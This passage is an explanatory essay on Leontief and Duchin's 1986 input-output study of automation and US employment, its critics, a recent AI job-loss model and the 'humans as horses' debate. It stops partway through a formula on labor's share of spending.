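# The Leontief–Duchin automation study in the debate on AI and jobs

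## The 1986 study and Leontief's warnings

*The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), by the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin, studies how computers would change employment in the United States by the year 2000. It uses an input-output model, which is a table of what each industry buys from every other. Economists use the table to compute the output and labor that a given demand requires. In an example from the economics site Econlib, they could estimate how much more leather, labor and machinery a 10 percent rise in shoe production would take.

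In the seven years before the book came out, Leontief also wrote several short pieces, without Duchin, warning that computers would make human labor steadily less important. These warnings differ a good deal from the book, though the two are easily mistaken for a single prediction. Whether Leontief looks right or wrong today depends partly on whether he is judged by the book or by the warnings.

### Leontief, Duchin and their institute

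Leontief studied in Leningrad and Berlin in the 1920s, came to the United States in 1931 and spent most of his career at Harvard. He won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973 for developing the input-output method. His Harvard colleague Robert Dorfman wrote in *Wassily Leontief's Contribution to Economics* (1973) that "whoever thinks of Wassily Leontief thinks of input-output, and vice versa," but went on to argue that there was more to Leontief than that. By the late 1970s Leontief was running the Institute for Economic Analysis at New York University.

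Duchin's first degree was in experimental psychology. In 1973 she earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, with a dissertation on the city's new rent control law. She joined Leontief at New York University in 1977, became director of the institute in 1985 and stayed until 1996.

Leontief's warnings began with a 1979 article in the economics magazine *Challenge*. He followed it with an essay in *Scientific American* in 1982 and a 1983 paper for the National Academy of Engineering, in which he compared workers with horses. The institute published its own research in 1984 in a final report, *The impacts of automation on employment, 1963-2000*, and Oxford University Press published the book in March 1986.

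All of these works are about technological unemployment, meaning joblessness that occurs when machines replace workers faster than those workers find other jobs. Economists often use the term more loosely. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, reviewed 153 articles from twelve major economics journals and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. Some economists mean that people in one occupation lose their work to a machine, while others mean that the unemployment rate rises across the whole economy. It is often unclear how long either has to last. If typists lose their jobs to word processors and find new ones two years later, one economist can count that as technological unemployment and another as evidence against it.

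Leontief also wrote of "voluntary" technological unemployment, by which he meant the extra leisure that workers take when rising pay lets them work fewer hours. The definition above excludes this because nobody is jobless, but a good part of his argument depends on it.

### The argument of 1979

Leontief based the *Challenge* article, *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), on testimony he had given to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress earlier that year. Its central evidence is the shortening of the average working week in manufacturing, from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 by the mid-1940s. Together with longer schooling, this took many millions of working hours off the labor market. Machines had been replacing labor throughout that period, and Americans had absorbed the loss of work by working less while earning more.

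The workweek then stopped shrinking, although businesses kept introducing new labor-saving machinery. In 1977 it was still 41.8 hours after adjustment for vacations and holidays. Leontief concluded that such machinery, which had once given workers more leisure, would now cause structural unemployment, which does not go away when business picks up.

The argument's weak point is its timing. By 1979 the working week had been flat for more than thirty years, and unemployment had been low for much of that time. The National Academies' research review *Technology and Employment* (1987) puts it at 3.8 percent in 1966. Something other than shorter hours must have been absorbing the displaced labor, and the article does not explain what it was or why it should stop.

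Leontief argued more convincingly that the usual statistics could hide the problem. He wrote that handling a million long-distance calls had taken several thousand switchboard operators thirty years earlier, and took a few dozen by 1979. Labor productivity, measured as calls per operator, had soared. It would be higher still when one operator remained, and infinite once that operator was dismissed. Rising output per worker therefore does not necessarily mean that workers are becoming more useful to their employers.

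He also rejected several remedies. Wage cuts would delay the adoption of machines only for a while, he argued, because machines would keep improving and wages could not keep falling. He called favoring labor-intensive methods over labor-saving ones "Luddite medicine", after the English textile workers who wrecked knitting machines in the early nineteenth century, and said it would do more harm than the disease. More investment would help only a little. He estimated that creating one additional job might have cost $10,000 twenty years earlier, cost $20,000 in 1979, and would easily cost $50,000 or more twenty years later. Faster investment would also bring in labor-saving machines faster. One of his researchers had just visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million to build and ran with fewer than fifty men per shift, or more than $9 million for each man on shift.

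Leontief wanted to resume the shortening of work time as a matter of policy and to make up the lost earnings from outside the labor market. He thought a pay rise large enough to make people choose shorter hours again would push labor's share of national income so high that productive investment would fall. He proposed instead to extend what the tax system, Social Security and unemployment benefits already did, and pointed to the European practice of paying supplements to people who work less than normal hours.

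### The essay of 1982

Three years later Leontief put the case to a much larger audience in *The Distribution of Work and Income*, an article in the September 1982 issue of Scientific American. The issue was devoted to the mechanization of work and included other articles on subjects such as factories, farming, mining and the office.

Leontief knew that earlier generations had worried about machines and that living standards had risen all the same. He expected a different outcome this time because earlier machines had replaced only muscle. People still had to guide them, and as the machines became more intricate, the work required more mental skill, so demand for labor and wages both grew. Computers, he argued, were taking over the functions of the nervous system, in service industries as well as in factories, and were moving from simple mental tasks to complex ones. Workers who left the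 farm for the factory, or the factory for the office, had always moved to work that machines could not do, and there would be less of that work if machines could also do mental tasks.

In a September 1983 article, *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income*, Leontief also argued that competitive markets had distributed income tolerably well since the nineteenth century because the technology of the time happened to strengthen labor's position. If technology weakened that position, he reasoned, the same markets would distribute income less well.

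Timothy Taylor notes on the blog Conversable Economist that American unemployment was above 10 percent from the month the essay came out until June 1983. Leontief thought this was more than an ordinary recession, because he saw unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next, as one would expect if machines were permanently displacing workers. But he inferred this trend from a short and turbulent period, the 1970s and the slump that followed. The trend could have had several other causes, and it did not continue.

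Leontief's proposals on work and income were much the same as in 1979, but he now had better illustrations. Adam and Eve, he wrote, lived well in Paradise without working. If technology returned people there tomorrow, nobody would have a job or earn a wage, and everyone would starve among plenty until new income policies were devised. The only problem in this story is distribution, since there is enough of everything.

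His other illustration was a prosperous Iowa farm. Fifty years earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and most of its income was a wage for that labor. By 1982 the farm was mechanized and the family worked much shorter hours. Its labor income was probably little higher and perhaps lower, but the return on its machinery more than made up the difference. The change was painless because the same people earned both the wage and the return on the machinery. Leontief wanted public policy to do for wage earners what ownership had done for the farmer, by transferring to them part of the income that went to others.

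Taylor's objection to Leontief's farm example is a good one. Between 25 and 30 percent of American workers were in agriculture fifty years before the essay, and only 2 or 3 percent in 1982. For every family that stayed and prospered, about nine others had left farming, and the transition was far more than a bookkeeping entry for them. This makes Leontief's example too optimistic, but I would add that it also means the economy had already come through an enormous displacement of workers.

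Taylor also points out that the essay barely discusses new industries. If technology only made existing goods with less labor, people might well have either more leisure or more unemployment. But technology also creates products that people did not have before and are willing to work for. These may absorb the labor saved elsewhere, a possibility missing from the 1979 argument about the working week.

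### From the warnings to the book

Leontief gave the keynote speech at the National Academy of Engineering's 1983 symposium on technology and employment, which *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* mentions in arguing that he could not fairly be called a Luddite. His paper opens the symposium volume, the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), and the blog Fabius Maximus reprinted it in 2015. Besides the horse comparison, the paper has an answer of sorts to the point about new work. Leontief accepted that people spend more on services as they grow richer, and that this shift was creating jobs while computers removed others. But he expected the shift to slow once services made up most of the economy, after which computers would remove more jobs than it created.

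He also admitted that employment statistics showed only the combined result of the two processes. Separating them would require a far more detailed and factual analysis of how computers were affecting each kind of work, and nobody had completed one for the United States. Leontief wrote in the *Scientific American* essay that only Austria had produced a systematic assessment, and he recommended the Austrian study as the best available model for projecting American conditions in 1990 (quoted in Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori, *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, 1987). The institute's 1984 report and the 1986 book supplied the American study.

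The 1986 study's conclusion was milder than Leontief's warnings. Leontief and Duchin looked closely at manufacturing, office work, education and health care, and counted both the workers who would build the new computer-based equipment and those it would replace. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy moved smoothly from the old technologies to the new.

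Even so, the study did not conclude that computers would eliminate no jobs. The National Academies summarized it as projecting that employment in 2000 would be 8 to 12 percent lower than the same output would have required with unchanged technology, and considered even this too negative for the evidence behind it. The study's conclusion also depends heavily on the condition that the transition be smooth. Technological unemployment arises when displaced workers do not find other work quickly enough, so assuming a smooth transition more or less means assuming that they will.

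Someone could hold both views without contradiction, because the warnings are mostly about the long run and give no date by which labor must have lost its place, while the book stops at 2000. They differ about the present. In 1982 Leontief thought that the rise in unemployment had already begun, but the book gives much less reason to expect it to continue through the following decade and a half.

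### AI in the discussion of 1983 and 1984

AI researchers took an interest in this work while it was under way. The program of a 1983 AI conference lists Duchin on a panel about occupations and income with the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the personal computing pioneer Alan Kay. The next year, Nilsson published an article on the subject in *AI Magazine*, in which he thanked Leontief and Duchin for their advice.

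Nilsson's *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) argued that AI will drastically reduce the need for human toil and that people ought to be pleased about it. Nilsson supposed that most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He found it paradoxical that they fear losing work they do not much want, and he gave an economic and a psychological reason for the fear. The economic reason is close to Leontief's Paradise, where wages disappear along with the work. Nilsson ended with the problems of moving toward the kind of economy that AI would make possible.

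Nilsson's view of how much work would remain was closer to Leontief's warnings than to the projection that Leontief and Duchin's institute published the same year. He was making a claim about what AI would eventually be able to do, while the institute projected how many workers American industries would need by 2000, given the computers they were likely to have installed by then.

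## What the model projected and which assumptions drove it

Leontief and Duchin could use case studies of offices and factories to estimate roughly how much labor a machine saved where it was used. They also needed to count the people who built the machine and the people who supplied those builders with steel and electricity. Ayres and colleagues thought input-output analysis was powerful because it includes the effects on other industries as well as on the one that adopts the technology.

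### From demand to jobs

The calculation starts from final demand, which is what households, government, investors and foreign buyers purchase. Industries have to produce that much, plus everything they use up along the way. Write x for the list of industry outputs, f for the list of final demands and A for the table of technical coefficients. Each technical coefficient is the amount of one industry's product that goes into one unit of another's. Then

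x = Ax + f

where Ax is what industries buy from each other. Solving for output gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. To get employment, multiply each industry's output by its labor coefficient, the number of workers it needs per unit of output, and add up the results.

Take an economy with two industries, goods and services. A unit of goods uses up 0.2 units of goods and 0.1 of services, and a unit of services uses up 0.3 of goods and 0.2 of services:

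A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.1, 0.2]]

Final demand is 100 units of goods and 200 of services. Producing those takes another 80 units of goods and 50 of services as inputs, which in turn take 31 and 18, and so on in shrinking rounds. The formula adds final demand and all the rounds of inputs in one step, giving total output of about 229.5 units of goods and 278.7 of services. If goods need half a worker per unit and services need one, employment is about 393 workers.

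If office machines halve the labor needed per unit of services, employment falls from 393 to about 254, a loss of 35 percent. Final demand would have to grow by about 55 percent to restore employment, or demand for services by about 77 percent if demand for goods stayed the same. The equations don't determine whether demand will grow that much, because the modeler supplies final demand, f, as an input.

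The study's model was far bigger, with 89 industries and 53 occupations, and it handled investment differently. In the small example, purchases of new machinery are simply part of f. Leontief and Duchin instead tied investment to the growth of output: an industry that is going to produce more next year has to buy equipment for it this year. In its simplest form, the equation for year t becomes

xₜ = Axₜ + B(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + fₜ

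where B lists the capital goods that each industry needs for one more unit of output, and f no longer includes investment. A bank that expands and computerizes now creates work for computer makers and their suppliers, and the model counts it.

In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1984) advised Congress that Leontief and Duchin's work showed how producing the new equipment could sustain manufacturing jobs through the end of the century. But the office expected the makers of factory automation to create fewer jobs than its users would lose. Jobs that depend on growing output are also less secure than they look, because an industry that stops expanding buys only replacement equipment.

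Describing the model as "dynamic" is a slight overstatement. Ayres and colleagues call it "quasi-static" because most of the change over time comes from outside it. Leontief and Duchin had to build their assumptions about the technology of 1990 and 2000 into the coefficients, starting from national tables for 1967, 1972 and 1977.

### Four scenarios

The fullest account of the projections for individual occupations comes from two critics, H. Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt of the Upjohn Institute, a nonprofit in Michigan that studies employment. Duchin gave them her data. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) describes four scenarios, each a projection of what would happen under certain assumptions.

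In S1, the baseline, neither automation nor any other technology advances after 1980. In S2 and S3 computers keep spreading, faster in S3 than in S2. All three scenarios use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of final demand, except that Leontief and Duchin allowed for more investment in computers where they thought it appropriate. All three require more workers than the country was likely to have. For S4, Leontief and Duchin kept the mix of demand from S3 and lowered its level until the number of jobs matched the expected labor force.

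Scenario S4 has full employment because Leontief and Duchin assumed it. Total employment in S4 grows by 34 percent between 1982 and 1995, but this reflects how many people they expected to be available for work and is not evidence that automation leaves the number of jobs unchanged. S4 can show how a given number of workers would divide among occupations.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1982 (thousands) | Jobs in 1995 (thousands) | Change |
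|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 107,284 | 143,753 | +34.0% |
| Professionals | 16,292 | 25,858 | +58.7% |
| Managers | 11,218 | 12,484 | +11.3% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3,270 | 4,761 | +45.6% |
| All clerical workers | 18,032 | 17,786 | −1.4% |
| Secretaries | 4,951 | 4,592 | −7.2% |
| Office machine operators | 811 | 224 | −72.4% |
| Bank tellers | 494 | 404 | −18.2% |
| Telephone operators | 355 | 356 | +0.3% |
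| Cashiers | 1,568 | 2,186 | +39.4% |

The model projected that clerical workers would fall from about one job in six to one in eight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected clerical employment to grow by 26.5 percent over the same years, according to a 1987 chapter by Hunt and Hunt. On a base of 18 million clerical jobs, the two projections differ by about five million. Both start from the same demand forecast, so most of the gap must come from different assumptions about how much office labor each unit of output would need.

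The effect of computers on total employment is the difference between the baseline and the scenarios with automation. The National Academies' figure for this difference in 2000 is 8 to 12 percent fewer workers, a labor saving of only about half a percent a year over the twenty years from 1980. An economy can absorb that without much trouble if demand grows at a roughly normal rate, which largely explains the book's mild conclusion.

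### From a word processor to a lost job

The projection for typists shows most clearly how the results depended on individual assumptions. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would affect all of a typist's work and save 80 percent of the time it took, and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. Together, these assumptions reduce the labor needed for typing, per unit of output, by 56 percent (0.8 × 0.7).

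Leontief and Duchin used the same method for secretaries but adjusted for the share of their time spent typing. They assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and that the rest typed for a fifth of their day, so typing made up about 39 percent of all secretarial time. Word processors alone would then cut secretarial labor per unit of output by about 22 percent. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that networks linking office machines would cut it further.

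The 80 percent has a thin basis. It fits an unsigned 1978 article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management*, which put the increase in output from word processing at 500 to 1,000 percent. Leontief and Duchin also cited studies with labor savings of up to 50 percent, and one of a research organization that saved 20 percent. Hunt and Hunt complain that they chose the most optimistic source without explaining why the others were less reasonable. (Hunt and Hunt themselves call an 80 percent saving a 500 percent gain in productivity. A typist who needs a fifth of the time produces five times as much, which is a gain of 400 percent.)

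The projected drop in typing labor depends heavily on the assumed labor saving. With 70 percent adoption, a 50 percent saving would reduce typing labor by 35 percent, and a 20 percent saving by 14 percent. The input-output equations calculate the effects across 89 industries with the same precision whichever figure is used.

### Hunt and Hunt's objections

The model projected that farm employment would rise by 46 percent, although it had been falling for generations and nobody in 1986 expected such a rise. Hunt and Hunt explain that Leontief and Duchin allowed productivity to grow only through computers, which could do little of the work on a farm. As demand for food rose, the model therefore added farm workers in proportion.

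Leontief and Duchin held everything else constant because that was the cleanest way to isolate the effect of one technology. The percentage effect can remain fairly accurate even if the baseline is poor. If other inventions had cut every labor coefficient in the two-industry example by a fifth, halving the services coefficient would still have removed 35 percent of the jobs, but that would have been about 111 jobs instead of 139.

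The occupational projections are more fragile, particularly in S4. Total employment in S4 is fixed, so the extra 1.5 million farm workers have to come from other occupations. If Leontief and Duchin had assumed the usual productivity growth in farming and other lightly computerized industries, the same labor force could have met a higher level of demand, and the extra output would have required more clerks. The projected fall in clerical jobs is only 1.4 percent, so this change alone might have turned it into a rise, unless clerical work had seen the same productivity gains.

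Hunt and Hunt also doubt that computers would add to ordinary productivity growth. A firm that buys computers may buy less of other labor-saving equipment, and so get from computers the growth it would otherwise have got from that equipment. If so, comparing a computerized economy with one in which nothing improves exaggerates the effect of computers. Isolating one technology does not answer this objection, which calls for a baseline with realistic productivity growth in each industry. Hunt and Hunt thought even extending past employment trends would have been an improvement.

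They criticize the treatment of demand just as firmly. If office automation were as powerful as Leontief and Duchin supposed, it would make banking, insurance and other office-heavy services cheaper. Customers would buy more of them, and firms would invent services that had not been worth offering before. Leontief and Duchin changed how industries produced but barely changed what people bought. S4 adjusts demand, but only to fit the supply of labor.

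How much this omission matters depends on the industry. The National Academies describe a study by Levy and colleagues of five industries between 1960 and 1980. In coal mining, iron mining and aluminum, technological change lowered prices enough to raise sales and, on balance, employment. In steel and automobiles, demand did not grow enough to make up for the labor saved. Correcting Leontief and Duchin's model would therefore have required estimating how buyers respond to price in each of 89 industries, and every estimate would have been open to dispute. By fixing demand, they properly answered the narrower question of how many workers a particular output would require, but their answer is not a forecast of employment.

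Leontief and Duchin's treatment of new office work is harder to defend. They accepted that people with access to a word processor ask for more typing, but thought that this would be temporary and that good management could eliminate it. Hunt and Hunt call the idea "untenable". Offices buy word processors partly because they want more drafts, more form letters and more up-to-date reports. If the volume of typing given to word processor users had tripled, the 80 percent saving would have shrunk to 40 percent, and the overall fall in typing labor would have been 28 percent instead of 56.

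Data from 1972 to 1982 supported the Hunts. Computers were already common in large offices, yet clerical workers' share of employment within industries rose slightly. The Hunts estimated that this added about 450,000 clerical jobs, beyond those from economic growth and the expansion of office-heavy industries. In finance, which had invested heavily in computers, the effect was negative. Leontief and Duchin's projection required nearly all redrafting to disappear, in every industry and in firms of every size, though they could reply that some of it is waste that firms eventually stop paying for. They even applied the saving to offices with a single secretary, who would still be needed if the work took half as long.

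Hunt and Hunt's last complaint was that the model's elegance could lead readers to think it had produced the predictions by itself, when the adoption rates and labor savings were judgments. They did not object to using judgment, which any forecast of a new technology requires. They also credited Leontief and Duchin with stating their assumptions openly, and wanted the Bureau of Labor Statistics to do the same. This openness is a real merit of the study, because anyone who finds 80 percent too high can substitute 50 percent and work out what changes, which they could not do if the adjustments were undisclosed.

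### What a current model of AI adds

Economists who model AI today can include much of what Leontief and Duchin left out. Wang and Wong's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (2025), a working paper in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's 2026 series, starts from a standard model of job search. Firms advertise jobs when they expect to profit from them, unemployed people take time to find work, and the two sides bargain over pay. In the model, AI learns from the workers who use it and makes them more productive. It also gives firms chances to replace those workers, which firms take when the two sides can't agree on a lower wage.

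Wang and Wong fit their model to the United States and project a threefold gain in productivity (more exactly, 366 percent) and a 23 percent loss of employment, about half of it within five years. Employment falls from 95 percent of the workforce to about 73 percent, even though AI also encourages firms to create jobs.

Leontief and Duchin assumed a smooth transition and scaled demand to reach full employment, so their scenario S4 could not produce technological unemployment. Wang and Wong's model can, because displaced workers must search for jobs and firms decide whether to hire. Higher productivity also affects hiring in their model, unlike in Leontief and Duchin's 1986 study.

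Other gaps remain, and one is wider than before. Wang and Wong's model has a single kind of output and no separate industries or occupations, so it cannot be used to compare tellers with cashiers. It also cannot be used to test whether cheaper banking would increase demand enough to keep bank staff employed, because the economy in the model always consumes whatever it produces. The model has no counterpart to Levy and colleagues' contrast between coal and steel.

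The size of the job loss, meanwhile, depends on very little. Wang and Wong write the growth rate of AI's capability as

μH − δ

where H is the share of the workforce in employment, μ is how fast AI learns from workers, and δ is how fast its capability decays through errors. As AI displaces workers it has fewer people to learn from, and its progress slows. It stops when μH equals δ, so long-run employment is δ/μ. Wang and Wong set δ at 0.462 and μ at 0.632, and dividing one by the other gives 73 percent. A separate number for how exposed jobs are to replacement by AI affects the path that employment takes, but not the level at which it settles.

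Both numbers are given to three decimal places, a precision their basis does not justify. Wang and Wong base the decay rate on Moore's law, a rule of thumb about how quickly computer chips improve, which they take to mean that an AI system loses half its capability in eighteen months. They also consider an error rate of 4 percent a month, which gives a δ of 0.489. The two values are close, as they say, but using the second would reduce the job loss from 23 to about 19 percent.

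The learning rate is even more doubtful. Wang and Wong start from 0.001, a common setting for the size of a neural network's adjustments during training. They apply it once an hour over a working year and assume that 30 percent of workers use AI. But this setting does not measure how much an AI system learns from an hour in an office. They note that it ranges from 0.0001 to 0.01 in practice. At 0.0001, AI's capability would decay even with everyone at work, and there would be no lasting job loss. At 0.01, the formula would leave about 7 percent of the workforce employed if firms still chose to replace workers.

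The form of the equation matters as much as the numbers because it makes AI's progress depend on human employment, which puts a floor under employment. If AI could improve without people using it at work, that floor would disappear. Wang and Wong also find that if replacing workers costs more, or if firms have more bargaining power, the same economy can settle in either of two states. In one, AI improves without limit and employment rises modestly. They present this as a reason to regard AI's effects as highly unpredictable, which seems a better guide to their results than the 23 percent figure.

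The practical lesson for modeling AI and jobs is to express the decisive assumptions as quantities people can observe. Leontief and Duchin's 80 percent figure was probably wrong, but an office manager with a stopwatch could have tested it in 1986. It is much less clear what anyone could measure to test whether μ is 0.632.

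## How recent writing on AI uses the study and the horse comparison

People who write about AI mostly cite Leontief's horse comparison, which comes from his 1983 paper and has no model behind it. Few seem to use the 1986 book, although readers can still test its assumptions.

### Who cites the book

EconPapers, an online index of economics research, lists 76 citations of Leontief and Duchin's book. Many are by specialists in input-output analysis and structural change, on subjects as unrelated to automation as cobalt supply, Irish carbon emissions and the risk of terrorism to infrastructure. Only five of the listed works date from 2023 or later, and none has AI in its title. The closest is a 2024 article by Yeongjun Yeo and Sungmoon Jung on the digital transformation of the Korean economy. Such indexes miss most books, reports and journalism, so there may be other uses, but no AI study from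 2024 to 2026 appears to use the book's model or projections.

Input-output economists still remember the study. Serrano's *The essentials of Leontief and Duchin (1986) The Future Impact of Automation* presented the book at the field's international conference in Sardinia, with contributions from Duchin and material from the archives. The session marked fifty years since Leontief's Nobel Prize.

Economists who study AI and jobs have settled on a different starting point from Leontief and Duchin's. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) begins with production functions and a framework that breaks occupations into tasks, then compares measures of exposure, meaning how many of those tasks AI could do or speed up. Economists can measure exposure without knowing what industries buy from each other, but the measure alone leaves out the effects on suppliers that Leontief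 and Duchin included.

### What Leontief wrote about horses

In the Fortune article *Humans could go the way of horses*, Edwards (2026) attributes the title's words to Leontief. According to a footnote, Leontief's original wording was longer, and others have shortened it over time. In the text that Fabius Maximus reprinted, Leontief wrote that the leading role of humans in production was "bound to diminish", and compared it with farm horses' role, which tractors "first diminished and then eliminated".

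The short version uses "could", which is less certain than Leontief's "bound to". But it also makes a stronger claim, because going the way of horses means that human work all but disappears. Leontief's sentence claimed only that the human role would shrink, though the comparison certainly suggests more. He based the claim on workers who follow specific instructions. Later in the paper he called creative imagination the one faculty machines seemed unable to replace. That exception would not save many jobs, since he thought only a few people's imagination ever wins wide recognition.

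*Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 Foreign Affairs article by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, quotes Leontief's sentence but omits its references to farming and tractors, as the Fortune footnote does. The BCG Henderson Institute (2024), a consulting firm's think tank, wrote that Leontief had "concluded" that human labor would go the way of the horse after the automobile arrived. That phrase may come partly from the 2015 article's headline. The website For Work / Against Work gives another wording of Leontief's sentence and cites page 3 of the National Research Council volume.

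The date given for Leontief's warning also varies. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, quoted him as doubting that new industries could employ everybody who wants a job, and dated the remark to 1952. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, attributed the same words to a New York Times interview from February 1983. The later reference names the interviewer and the day, so it is probably a correction. The date affects how the prediction is judged, because the postwar boom would count as evidence against a warning made in 1952.

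In 1983, Leontief used the comparison with horses both to make a forecast and to give a counterexample. Some economists held that a worker who loses a job in one industry will necessarily find one in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief replied that one might as well say that horses displaced from transport and farming must have found other productive work. This counterexample doesn't depend on timing, and it can be sound even if the forecast fails.

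### The comparison as an argument

*Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a New York Times column, reported that most economists still rejected the comparison but that the consensus was starting to fray. People who defend it today can admit that Leontief's own predictions failed, because the argument does not depend on them:

1. Horses kept their work through centuries of new technology, including canals and railways.
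2. They lost it when a machine arrived that could do nearly everything they did.
3. AI could become that kind of general substitute for people.
4. So no economic law guarantees that people will keep their jobs.

The history behind the horse comparison is fairly well established. A horse towing a canal boat could pull about fifty times as much as one pulling a cart, so each ton of freight needed far fewer horses. But cheaper transport brought much more freight. Railways then replaced the long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches ran daily in early 1830 and one in 1833. Passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, though, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

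The economist Brian Albrecht, a critic of the comparison, writes in Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) that the American horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 farms had only about 3 million horses and mules.

The decline of horses did not look inevitable for a long time. In 1915 a tractor company told farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. The gaps in what AI can do today are therefore poor evidence that people will always have work, but the history of tractors doesn't show that those gaps will close either. Whether they close depends on AI, and most of the replies to Leontief are really about whether AI could become a general substitute for human workers.

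### Comparative advantage and the cost of a horse

One argument is that comparative advantage would protect human jobs even from a machine that was better at everything. Under this principle, two producers gain by specializing even when one is worse at every task, as long as the weaker one takes the task where its disadvantage is smallest. In 2015 the economists Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth argued on this basis that most workers would still have useful tasks even if robots became considerably more capable. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) applied the same reasoning to horses and pointed out that demand for their labor had collapsed anyway.

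Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 4 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plow 6 acres or haul 60 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but each acre it plows means 10 fewer ton-miles hauled, compared with only 4 for the horse. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in plowing. If the horse plows an acre that the tractor would have plowed, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles.

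At 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day to its owner. If feed, stabling and care cost $1.20 a day, the owner does better without it. The owner can use comparative advantage to choose the horse's job, but whether to keep the horse depends on what that job earns and what the horse costs.

Tractors also made horses cheaper to keep. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline in horses but did not stop it. Feed was only part of the cost, and tractors did much less to reduce the cost of stabling, veterinary care or the farmer's time.

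The comparison with people is weaker here, because AI might make most of what people need, including services, cheap enough that even a low wage would buy a decent living. But Leontief thought wages had little room to fall, and land and energy could stay expensive because machines need them too. Employers also pay for a worker's equipment, supervision and mistakes on top of the wage. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that the worker adds enough to cover these costs.

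### New tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo's answer to Leontief is that people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, and horses did not. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the economy uses a range of tasks that runs from N − 1 to N, in order of complexity. Machines can do every task up to a point I. People must do the rest, a range of length

N − I

Automation raises I, which shrinks the range of tasks left to people. A new task raises N and replaces the simplest task, which widens that range again. If I and N rise at the same rate, people keep the same share of tasks however long automation continues. Automation also has a stabilizing effect in the model because it lowers the cost of producing with labor, so firms gain less from automating further and more from creating new tasks for people.

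As evidence, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about 60 percent of the roughly 50 million jobs the United States added between 1980 and 2015 are associated with faster growth in occupations that had new job titles. This correlation doesn't show that new titles caused the growth, because an occupation that was already growing quickly in 1980 might well have had both new titles and more growth to come.

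The harder problem is that the model assumes people have an advantage in new tasks. If AI could do each new task as soon as it appeared, the automation threshold I would rise along with N, and people would get the work only where they were cheaper than the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept something close to this, since their model ends in full automation if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. They compare that outcome to Leontief's "horse equilibrium". They doubt that AI must become a general substitute, but they do not claim that an economic law prevents it.

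Advisorpedia's *When Supply Outruns Demand*, whose writer co-authored a rival model, objects that very few people can invent new tasks. This mostly misses the point, because workers only have to perform new tasks. Most programmers, for example, had no part in inventing programming. RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses* makes the better objection that being adaptable helps workers only if there is work left that machines can't do. RethinkX also claims that such work is vanishing. That is a much stronger claim, and it needs evidence about AI, which the history of horses cannot provide.

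### Tools, ownership and votes

In *What About The Horses?* (2025), which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tabarrok counts AI as a perfect substitute for people only if one AI system replaces the same number of them in every task. A system that could do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists would not be a perfect substitute, and people could specialize in tasks where its advantage was small. Tabarrok argues that engines, by contrast, were about a hundred times better than horses at everything.

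Early gasoline tractors could plow but could not cultivate a field with crops growing in it. The first general-purpose tractor that could do so, the Farmall, arrived only in 1924. Engines were imperfect substitutes for horses for years but still replaced them. Tabarrok's argument does not rest entirely on how well engines could substitute for horses. He grants that specialization can raise what people produce without raising their pay, if the price of their products falls faster than their output grows.

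Tabarrok also argues that people can use capital and technology. Unlike a horse, a farmer can drive a tractor, so the machine that displaced horses made farmers more productive. This difference is real but one of degree, because a canal boat is also capital and multiplied the load a horse could move. Investors will keep buying tools for people only while a person with tools earns them more than a machine working alone. If AI could drive the tractor as well as the farmer, the farmer's ability to drive it would be worth little. Tabarrok acknowledges a bad case in which fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence replace many workers but add little to growth.

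His last point is that people own the AI and will spend the proceeds partly on things that people make. Brynjolfsson and McAfee likewise list people's ability to own capital, vote and revolt among the differences that Leontief missed. But Leontief did mention the vote in the 1983 paper, where he joked that horses with a vote would have got a very different deal, and that Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget.

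Ownership and votes could protect people even if AI did every task, but they protect incomes more directly than jobs. Ownership is also very uneven, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 percent of the wealth. Their example of a shared dividend is Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. A payment of that size would help, but it is far less than a year's wages.

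### What zero human labor would require

Albrecht turns Leontief's own accounting against the comparison. For demand for human labor to collapse, he writes, no dollar that anyone spends can pass through human hands at any point in the supply chain. A cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who built the truck. Let sᵢ be the share of spending that goes to product i, and hᵢ the share of its price that pays for human labor along the whole chain. Labor's share of all spending is then

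S = Σ sᵢhᵢ

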